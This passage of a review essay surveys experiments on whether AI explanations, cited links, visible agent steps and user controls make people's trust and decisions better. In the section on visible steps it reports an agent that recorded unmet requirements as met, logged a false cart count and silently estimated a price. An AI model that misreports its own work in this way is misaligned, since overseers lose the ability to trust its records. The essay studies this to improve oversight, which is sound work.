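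People followed the AI's predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The persuasive style had a similar effect that fell just short of statistical significance, and the extremely persuasive style had a smaller effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason and found that much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

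An invented example shows how reliance can rise without any change in accuracy. Suppose that the AI is right on 14 of 20 questions with two possible answers. Without explanations, a participant follows 12 of the 14 right predictions and 3 of the 6 wrong ones. With explanations, the same person follows 13 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones:

| | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Total followed | Correct decisions |
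|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 12 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 15 | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| With explanation | 13 of 14 | 4 of 6 | 17 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

A company that measured only how often customers accepted the advice would conclude that its explanations worked.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for factual questions. Participants answered eight questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and explanations made them agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Most participants therefore had little knowledge to check the explanations against, which probably made the explanations more persuasive than they would be to someone who knew the subject.

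In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people used ChatGPT itself. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of these the participant submitted the wrong answer too. Participants were no less confident in those wrong answers, averaging 6.15 out of 7, than in the right answers they had accepted from ChatGPT, where they averaged 5.97, though the numbers are small.

The kind of explanation can matter too. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the output, such as an income at which the bank would have approved the loan. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values made people rely on the system significantly more than no explanation did, while those that gave a single value did not. An explanation about income is of little use to someone who can't see the applicant's income, and the effect disappeared when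 the experimenters hid some key features of the case.

### Whether decisions improve

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies that measured how accurately people classified cases. People who received AI advice with explanations were considerably more accurate than people who received no advice (effect size 0.52), but only slightly more accurate than people who received the AI's advice alone (effect size 0.09).

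The 0.52 is the relevant figure for a bank that has no AI advice and is considering a system with explanations, while the 0.09 is relevant for a bank that already gives its loan officers the AI's answers and is considering adding explanations. The larger figure includes the benefit of the answers themselves, which may come from a model that is better at the task than the person. A vendor could therefore quote the 0.52 accurately and still give a very misleading impression of what explanations add.

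If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would mean about six more correct decisions in every 100, and an effect of 0.09 about one more. The difference between these figures would not be the exact benefit of the AI's answers, because the two comparisons rest on partly different studies.

Even the one extra decision is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking at matters such as whether the researchers had assigned participants to groups at random and whether they had excluded some of them afterwards:

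| Comparison | Studies | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no advice | All | 0.52 |
| Explained advice and AI advice alone | All | 0.09 |
| Explained advice and AI advice alone | High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Explained advice and AI advice alone | Some concerns | 0.11 |
| Explained advice and AI advice alone | Low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |

Explanations seemed to add less in more careful studies. The best studies are compatible with anything from a slight loss of accuracy to a small positive effect of about 0.14. By contrast, the benefit of explained advice over no advice was, if anything, larger in the low-risk studies, at 0.62. The type of explanation also made no significant difference, whether it listed important features, gave similar examples or described counterfactuals.

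An average near zero could mean that explanations never matter, or that they help in some tasks and do harm in others. Results varied moderately between the studies that compared explained advice with AI advice alone, and a few unusual results caused most of the variation. Haag thinks an explanation's value depends on how well it suits the task. The meta-analysis covers only decisions between fixed options and does not measure whether people learned anything, how long they took, or whether their confidence was justified.

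### Confidence without better judgement

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng et al., 2026) separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation within the same decision. Each of 27 master's students worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, which required them to find the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape from eight options. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change it again. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

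| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy by almost 13 points and left their confidence about the same. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In a separate analysis of 206 decisions, Cohen and colleagues checked whether explanations helped when the AI was wrong. Students were right in 33.7% of those cases both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly after the explanation, from 64.8% to 62.0%.

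With 27 students, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. No group reconsidered for a third time without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from another look at the puzzle. But a second experiment with 100 students had a similar result. Students who worked alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right. Those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding an explanation made no significant difference.

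Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They distinguish calibration from discrimination. People are well *calibrated* if the answers they rate as 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. They *discriminate* well if they give higher ratings to right answers than to wrong ones. Someone who rates every answer from an 80% accurate model as 80% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between right and wrong answers.

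Across the experiments, which had 301 participants, people overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording so that an explanation began with an expression of doubt when the model's internal probabilities showed that it was unsure. With this change, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

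If length alone can persuade, an explanation with no content might too, as Liao and Sundar's argument about cues predicts. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues reported a small laboratory study of a nutrition app in which empty explanations produced trust ratings similar to those for real ones. There is little other evidence, partly because studies more often use empty explanations as the control condition. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), for example, the "no explanation" group saw a text that only restated the AI's verdict and how certain it was. Every group saw a text, so the experiment cannot show whether the restatement itself was persuasive. If it was, comparisons of this kind understate the total effect of explanations on trust.

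Even experts respond to superficial features of explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. Coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were among the best signs that an AI's answer was right, but quotations and wording similar to the question were among the best predictors of which answer the players chose. Citing evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both.

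### When an explanation makes errors easier to spot

Some researchers reply that explanations fail mainly when checking them takes too much effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. For example, checking whether a marked route through a maze runs into a wall is quicker than finding a route. A written explanation of the pattern in a grid of shapes saves much less effort, because the reader still has to compare it with the shapes.

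Cohen and colleagues' third experiment supports this argument. They gave 80 students ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in which the task is to analyse a short written argument. The AI was right on six of the ten. This time its explanations helped a great deal:

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Accuracy |
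|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Because the AI was right 60% of the time, a group's accuracy is

0.6 × (share followed when right) + 0.4 × (share corrected when wrong).

Students who saw the AI's explanations answered correctly 89.2% of the time when the AI was right and 47.5% of the time when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 60% of the questions, their overall accuracy was 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. Compared with seeing the answer alone, they gained 16 points from following right answers more often and 8 points from correcting more of the wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which is what Schemmer and colleagues require for appropriate reliance. They still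 failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that these explanations helped because both the question and the explanation were in words, so students could compare the two step by step. However, the experiments also used different AI models, and the puzzle explanations may have been worse. With 20 students in each group, the size of the gain is also uncertain. These results don't establish that written explanations generally add 24 points in verbal tasks. Marusich and colleagues found no gain from written explanations, but nobody can verify from a paragraph whether a student with two absences and average study time will pass.

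In the egg-cooking experiment, explanations raised the success rate and reduced the number of attempts people needed. The explanations described which settings to leave alone and what range to try for the others, so people could act on them immediately. Feedback after every attempt showed whether a change had worked, whereas a person judging a loan application may wait years to find out whether the applicant repays.

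The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' study could likewise compare an explanation with the clues in the question. They abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues. This finding is observational, and AI systems that cite clues may also be better at answering. When players changed an answer, they said an explanation was the deciding factor only 4.4% of the time. They said they relied far more on whether the two AI systems on their team agreed (54.8%) and on their own knowledge (35.0%).

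The travel agent says it chose a 6 a.m. flight because the hotel's reception closes before the later flight lands. The user can easily check this reason if the agent shows the reception's opening hours. If the agent said only that the early flight offers "the best overall balance", the user would have to repeat the search to check it. Judging reasons by how easy they are to check therefore favours short, specific reasons over complete ones. But a reason that is easy to check may still be unfaithful to how the agent made its choice.

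### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people form their own view before they accept the AI's answer. This is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such methods reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that judged its designs by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the one that best reduced overreliance.

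Later results are mixed. The students in Cohen and colleagues' first experiment had to answer each puzzle before they saw the AI's answer, but the explanations still did not help them. When the AI contradicted them, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident. Answering first therefore protects people from bad advice only to the extent that their confidence is justified.

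The quiz players also had to agree on an answer before they saw the AI systems' suggestions. Their initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. When their initial answer was right, they switched to an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. However, when one AI system repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, they failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Once they had committed to an answer, they treated the system that agreed with them as confirmation. Since every team had to answer first, the tournament can't show how they would have done if they hadn't.

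*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues, which found that explanations showing how the AI's reasoning differs from a person's can help that person judge their own abilities, and so decide better when to delegate. An explanation that only defends the AI's answer doesn't show this difference. With a comparison, a loan officer who had worried about an applicant's age could learn that the model gave most weight to missed payments, and reconsider which of them was likely to be right.

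Thinking first also takes time. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which some measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. A traveller who has to plan the trip before seeing the agent's plan loses most of the benefit of using an agent. The method seems better suited to a few costly decisions, such as a non-refundable payment, than to every search.

### Clinicians

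Doctors can check an explanation against more knowledge than crowd workers can, and they have more to lose if they are wrong. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation. This count gives the same weight to a study with two doctors as to a survey of 295, and every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.

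The survey of 295 doctors in Taiwan found that those who considered an AI system's results more explainable were more willing to use it. Like Atf and Lewis's finding, this is a correlation, and does not show that adding an explanation would make doctors more willing to use a system.

In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 223 physicians reviewed X-rays with advice that either did or did not include marks on the image to show what it was based on. The marks improved the diagnoses of emergency and internal medicine physicians but not significantly those of radiologists, who presumably already knew where to look. Neither group became more confident, and trust stayed about the same among the physicians whose diagnoses improved. This is the reverse of what happened with the puzzles, and it means that a hospital that surveyed only its doctors' trust would have missed the benefit.

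Naiseh and colleagues studied cancer prescribing and found that physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant, and that some used explanations only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study by the same team, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. That is worse than no effect for a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a system's errors.

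### Short tasks and low stakes

Most of the participants outside medicine had little to lose. Marusich and colleagues paid people $5 for taking part, and most finished within 20 minutes. Cohen and colleagues paid students for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to be careful but put nothing of their own at risk. Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust requires a possible loss, so by that definition these experiments measure reliance better than trust. People might read an explanation more closely if their own loan or diagnosis depended on it. But some clinicians skipped explanations, which suggests that higher stakes do not guarantee attention when people are busy.

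The experiments were also too short to test Kästner and colleagues' claim that accurate explanations lead to well-founded trust in the long run. Results from the quiz tournament hint that practice matters. When the two AI systems on a team disagreed, players picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% of the time by the later rounds. But players saw the result of every question, so they may have learned which system to believe rather than how to read explanations.

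Finally, the AI systems in these experiments made many errors, often because the researchers had chosen questions the systems would get wrong. Theta was wrong half the time, and Cohen and colleagues fixed the error rate at 40% in two of their experiments. Today's best models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, following it every time is usually sensible, and users get little practice at spotting its errors. An explanation would then have to help a user notice the one wrong answer after 99 right ones, by which time the user may have stopped reading explanations.

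## Experiments on cited sources and visible records

Researchers have tested traceability much less than explainability. Their experiments mostly cover the small part of a record that users can see, such as the links under a chatbot's answer or the list of steps on an agent's screen. Even for these visible parts, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies have compared different kinds of supporting information. In existing experiments, links and visible steps tend to raise trust slightly. Accurate links also help people reject some wrong answers, although most people rarely open them.

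A link shows where a reader could check a claim, but not necessarily where the claim came from, so it is a poor substitute for a log. In two of the experiments below, ChatGPT wrote the answers and the researchers found the links with a separate search service. Readers could use those links to check an answer, but not to trace how ChatGPT produced it.

### Links and trust

Li and Aral ran the largest experiment in spring 2024 and reported it in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI search answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. They randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group saw the answers alone, another saw the same text with clickable links, and the others saw variations such as highlighting on uncertain statements. After each answer, participants rated how accurate,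 believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was on seven-point scales. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and then averaged all five.

Links raised average trust by 0.091 points, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations, which is well below the usual threshold for a small effect. The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of this result. When Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments at random, about 3% of the reshuffles produced a difference this large. Highlighting uncertain statements lowered trust by 0.157 points. A general explanation of how Google's AI search works made no difference.

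For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also prepared a version of the answer with one bad link, either broken or leading to an irrelevant page. Each person in the group with links saw the bad version for three of those questions. Their trust was 0.021 points lower for these answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated.

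The data support only the narrower claim that people hardly react to one bad link in an answer. They don't show that an answer with nothing but bad links would gain trust, because only one link in an answer was bad and any others could still have supported it. The bad link could also have lowered trust by about 0.05 points, half of what links added. People did not seem to react more when they paid more attention. Those with links spent about six seconds longer on each question, and longest on the first one they saw, but those whose first answer contained a bad link trusted it about as much as the others did.

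In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether even irrelevant citations raise trust. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants saw citations that matched the answer, while others saw random ones taken from answers to other people's questions. In the main analysis, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. Ding and colleagues state in the abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random, but they do not test directly whether this 0.13 differs from zero.

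The 0.27-point gap in ratings between valid and random citations is hard to explain. The citations appeared as numerals, and people saw a web address only if they held the mouse over one. They did this for 9.8% of the answers with citations. If only people who had seen an irrelevant address gave lower ratings, their ratings would have to have fallen by about 2.8 points (0.27 / 0.098). But answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55. Most of the gap probably reflects other differences between the people in the two groups.

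Participants who checked citations more often reported less trust. Checking might lower trust, or people who already doubt an answer might be more likely to check it. Doubt seems the better explanation, because people who had checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less.

Preference data also suggest that many people do not check citations closely. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two AI search answers users preferred, and found that irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Users who judged answers about scientific literature were more discerning. In *SciArena* (2025), they clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people preferred fewer but more varied citations and penalised answers whose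 citations did not match the reference list. People with scientific questions may know the literature better or have more reason to check it. However, a vote shows only which answer someone preferred, and they might not have relied on either.

### Links and better decisions

The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, whose results on explanations appear above, also tested whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The 308 participants saw some of the fictional chatbot's answers with three links to real and mostly accurate pages. The first two columns of figures below are the experiment's results. The other two follow from them, for a chatbot that is right half the time, as this one was, and for one that is right nine times in ten:

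| What came with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Accuracy, chatbot 50% right | Accuracy, chatbot 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Because the questions were hard, people who saw neither an explanation nor links followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Unlike explanations, links made people follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often.

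Links alone gave the best result with this chatbot. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate one, links with an explanation would do best once it was right more than about 57% of the time. However, someone who followed a 90% accurate chatbot every time would do better than everyone in the last column. People might also trust such a chatbot more readily, so the column is only a rough guide.

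Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. In the smaller study, where 16 people thought aloud as they worked, the rate was 64%. Laboratory studies of this kind may therefore overstate how often people check links on their own.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not open them and 19.5% for people who were given no links. Links also made people more confident when the chatbot was wrong. When its answer came without an explanation, links raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

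Warren and colleagues suggest that, because people opened so few links, the benefit may come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their content. This could explain why people followed right answers more often, but credible sites should also have made wrong answers more convincing, and people followed those less. Links raised accuracy on wrong answers by 7.9 points, and 4.4 of those points came from cases in which people opened a link, so reading the pages probably helped. This is uncertain, because people who open links may be more careful anyway.

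These links led to outside pages. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to traceability, because its citations linked a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the steps of the analysis behind them. In one experiment, people with these citations tended to judge correct claims as more accurate than people with no explanation did. In another, people judged incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with the program code or with nothing. The code also records the analysis, but the citations opened a window showing the relevant steps and results, which were probably easier to read. Similarly, a bank's loan officers might find a link to the missed payment that lowered a score more useful than the full log.

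### Visible steps

An agent can also show its steps while it works. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 employees of a car company, who sat in a mock-up of a car and gave a voice assistant requests such as finding a fast route to work with a McDonald's on the way. One version of the assistant acknowledged the request and then stayed silent until it had the result. The other announced, about every five seconds, what it was doing and what it had found. Everyone tried both versions, with and without a simulated driving task. The exchanges lasted 26 or 45 seconds in both versions, depending on the request.

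Kirmayr and colleagues report that trust was about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale when the assistant gave updates, an effect size of 0.38. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.6 points. The updates had a much larger effect on how fast the assistant seemed (effect size 1.01), and they also reduced frustration. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from a more pleasant wait rather than from knowing the steps. The experiment did not include a version that only said "working on it", which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

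The assistant followed a script in which every request succeeded, so participants had no errors to catch and the study cannot show whether the updates made their trust more accurate. In interviews afterwards, participants wanted detailed updates from a new assistant and fewer once it had proved reliable. They still wanted detail for unfamiliar requests and for those where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as sending an email.

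Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied records of an agent that made mistakes. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its actions next to screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed a false log entry that the agent had put three items in the cart, when the cart held two.

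In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the process looked reasonable. This is a problem for Lee and See's argument for showing people a machine's process, because people who see only a sensible plan may miss a careless step and still feel they have checked the work.

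The third study compared the ordinary record with an improved one that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step:

| | Ordinary record | Improved record |
|---|---|---|
| Results judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The improved record saved time but hardly changed accuracy, and it made people more confident when they missed errors. The green check marks may have contributed to this confidence, because they appeared wherever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it was not. All these differences are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. Participants could use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy.

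Showing people an agent's plan in advance does not seem to ensure that they trust it appropriately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that involving users in the planning did not produce appropriate trust in the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment. More than 80% of the experiment's open comments about an agent that worked from a visible plan were nevertheless positive.

More recent work on activity histories mostly concerns how people search them and supervise agents. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared how quickly and accurately eight people found information in an agent's history using two displays. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers described spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. It also cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents, in which the method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more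 than how well they corrected them. Users have little reason to trust an agent because of a log they have no time to read, though the log may still be useful after an accident.

### Reading a record and knowing that someone else reads it

A record could build trust because users read it themselves, or because they know someone competent reads it and will act on any problems. The experiments on links and visible steps mainly test what happens when users can read the record. Knowles and Richards's institutional argument needs evidence that people trust a system more when they know independent experts examine it. Participants in the studies reviewed here were never told that a system was logged or open to audit without also being shown some of the record.

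Ding and colleagues argue that being able to check an answer should increase trust whether or not the person checks it. Their participants trusted answers with citations more, yet left about 90% of those answers unchecked. Some may have assumed that a false citation would be too easy to expose, while others may have taken the citation numbers as a sign of quality. Both assumptions differ from knowing that an auditor has looked at the evidence.

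A record can protect people who never open it. Suppose that a fault makes the travel agent ignore the instruction about free cancellation for 1,000 customers. If one customer in 100 reads the record and half of those readers notice the fault, each customer has a 0.5% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If that customer's complaint makes the company repair the fault and refund everyone, the other 999 benefit too. This works for faults that affect many people. When an error affects only one customer, that customer has only a 0.5% chance of noticing it, and an auditor who reads a small sample of the records would probably miss it too.

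To test whether knowing about an audit builds trust, researchers could give four groups the same booking agent. They could tell the first group nothing about records, the second that the company keeps a log, the third that an outside auditor reads the log, and the fourth that the auditor has also forced the company to pay refunds. They could then compare how much each group lets the agent spend without approval, to see whether people respond to the log, the auditor or the refunds.

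To apply Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, the researchers would also make the agent worse for some people, let the auditor's published findings reflect the change, and see whether those people delegate less. Without this step, the experiment would measure only the effect of a sentence about auditing, which a company could write without having an auditor, and would differ little from a test of a certification seal.

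## Experiments on control and the ability to stop

People who never read an agent's log may still want to be able to overrule or stop the agent. Researchers have tested several such controls, including changing a system's output, editing its plan, approving its actions, and pausing or undoing them. People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can change its output. The results for AI agents are mixed, and people who could intervene often miss the errors that require intervention. Very few experiments test the ability to stop a system separately from other controls.

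### Changing an algorithm's output

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it predicts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people some control over the algorithm would make them more willing to use it. In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could get help from a statistical model, but knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

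One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and using their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions. A fourth group saw the model's predictions and could give them as much weight as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify it, and they predicted more accurately as a result. In the second study, the size of the permitted adjustments made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but not necessarily a lot.

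Accuracy can improve in this way even if the adjustments themselves are bad. Suppose that people's own predictions are off by 25 percentiles on average, and that 40% of people choose the model when they can't change it. The average error is then

0.4 × 17.5 + 0.6 × 25 = 22.

If the freedom to adjust raises the share who choose the model to 80%, but their adjustments increase its error to 19, the average error falls to

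0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 25 = 20.2.

With these invented numbers, the group does better as long as the adjusted predictions are off by less than 21.25. A limit on the adjustments makes this more likely. In the third study, people who could adjust the model only within limits performed better after feedback than those who could adjust it freely.

In the third study, people who could modify the model were also more likely to believe that it predicted better than they did, although everyone had the same model. The belief was probably correct, since people who used the model did better. But the extra trust came from having control and not from a better model, so it was not warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' terms. Having control might have raised people's opinion of a bad model in the same way.

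In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use another participant's predictions when they could modify them, so this preference is not specific to machines. Modifying a prediction is easier than stopping an agent, because the person sees each prediction before it has any effect. The travel agent's user has similar control when choosing a different hotel from a list, but much less once the agent has started paying.

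### Perceived and actual control

If people care little about how much control they have, even a control that does nothing might satisfy them. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) reported that people were more satisfied with their social media feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

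A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed. One group had a slider meant to change how popular the posts were, another had a slider that only shuffled the posts, and a third had no slider. The fake slider increased satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

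Satisfaction rose among people who moved the slider, but not among those who had it on the screen and didn't move it. This counts against the idea that people value a control they never use. However, people chose whether to move the slider, and those who expected more from it may have been both more likely to move it and more easily pleased.

A stop button might differ from a slider in this respect. A dull feed does its reader little harm, while an agent with a payment card can lose its user hundreds of euros. The user might value having a stop button without wanting to use it. Neither experiment involved this kind of risk, and both measured satisfaction with a feed rather than trust in a system.

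People can also have more control than they feel they have. The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019) describes a flight simulator experiment in which participants changed an aircraft's course to avoid a conflict. They pressed a button to carry out the change, then estimated how long the simulator took to confirm that it had worked. Psychologists take a shorter estimate as a sign that a person feels they caused the result. The estimates grew longer as the researchers automated more of the procedure. Someone who approves an agent's bookings with a single click might also feel that they had little to do with the outcome, even though the agent would have booked nothing without that click.

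### Resistance to autonomous AI

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from two decades of experiments on how people respond to AI, covering 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human doing the same job, with an effect size of −0.21. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20, a strong preference for the human, to 0.78, a strong preference for the AI.

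Resistance was greater when the AI had a lot of autonomy, but hardly differed between AI with and without an explanation:

| Type of AI | Effects | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| Limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| With an explanation | 13 | −0.22 |
| Without an explanation | 427 | −0.21 |

Only 13 effects involved an explanation, so the figures are too uncertain to conclude that control makes people accept AI and explanations do not. The true difference for explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.23. Explanations might therefore double the average resistance or remove it completely.

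The difference between extensive and limited autonomy, 0.23, is much less likely to be due to chance. But it is a comparison between studies, and nobody randomly assigned the studies to kinds of AI. Studies of highly autonomous AI may differ from the others in ways that also affect people's responses. For example, resistance averaged −0.27 when the alternative to the AI was a human expert and 0.01 when it was someone without expertise. Suppose that autonomy itself made no difference, and that the studies happened to be distributed like this:

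| Type of AI | Effects comparing it with an expert | Effects comparing it with a non-expert | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive autonomy | 338 | 13 | −0.26 |
| Limited autonomy | 16 | 70 | −0.04 |

This invented distribution would almost reproduce the observed averages even if autonomy had no effect. The real distribution is probably less lopsided, but several other differences could contribute. Resistance averaged −0.42 in work from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in work since 2020, so it also matters when researchers studied each kind of AI. People resisted robots most, at −0.83, but only 13 of the 440 effects involve robots, so they can explain little of the difference.

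Even if autonomy causes resistance, a stop button might not reduce it. Limiting a system's autonomy leaves more of the work or the decision to a person, but an AI travel agent that searches, chooses and pays by itself is still highly autonomous if its user can stop it. To find out whether the button makes people more willing to use the agent, researchers have to give some people an agent with the button and others an otherwise identical agent without it.

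### Approving plans and actions

In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, 248 people used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as making credit card payments and planning a trip. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Half of the participants could edit the plan. Independently of this, half could supervise the steps by approving each action, giving feedback or specifying a different action.

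Neither power had a significant effect on how much people said they trusted the agent, and neither made their trust more accurate. The experiment counted trust as accurate when people trusted a good plan or distrusted a bad one. In all four groups, people's trust in the plan was accurate about half the time. Three of the agent's six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all six would also have been right half the time. People came close to doing this, as their trust was accurate in 75% to 97% of cases when the plan was sound but in only 3% to 27% when it was flawed.

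The effect on results depended on where the agent went wrong. The table gives the share of participants whose task ended correctly:

| Task | No involvement | Supervised the steps | Edited the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan put two transactions into one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| The plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| The agent usually succeeded by itself | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
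| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped some people with the transactions, because the mistake was in the plan, and supervising the steps helped with the itinerary, because the mistake came later. But at least three quarters of every group failed at these two tasks. On the task that the agent could usually do alone, editing the plan made failure more likely. Across all tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. The harm may be a little greater than this result suggests, because the analysis left out four people who had each produced more than three bad plans.

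Participants with more control also found the work more demanding. If the travel agent's plan is good nine times out of ten, a user who has to review every plan does extra work each time and may spoil some of the good ones. Approval seems more useful where the agent is known to make mistakes, such as when choosing between itineraries, provided the user notices them.

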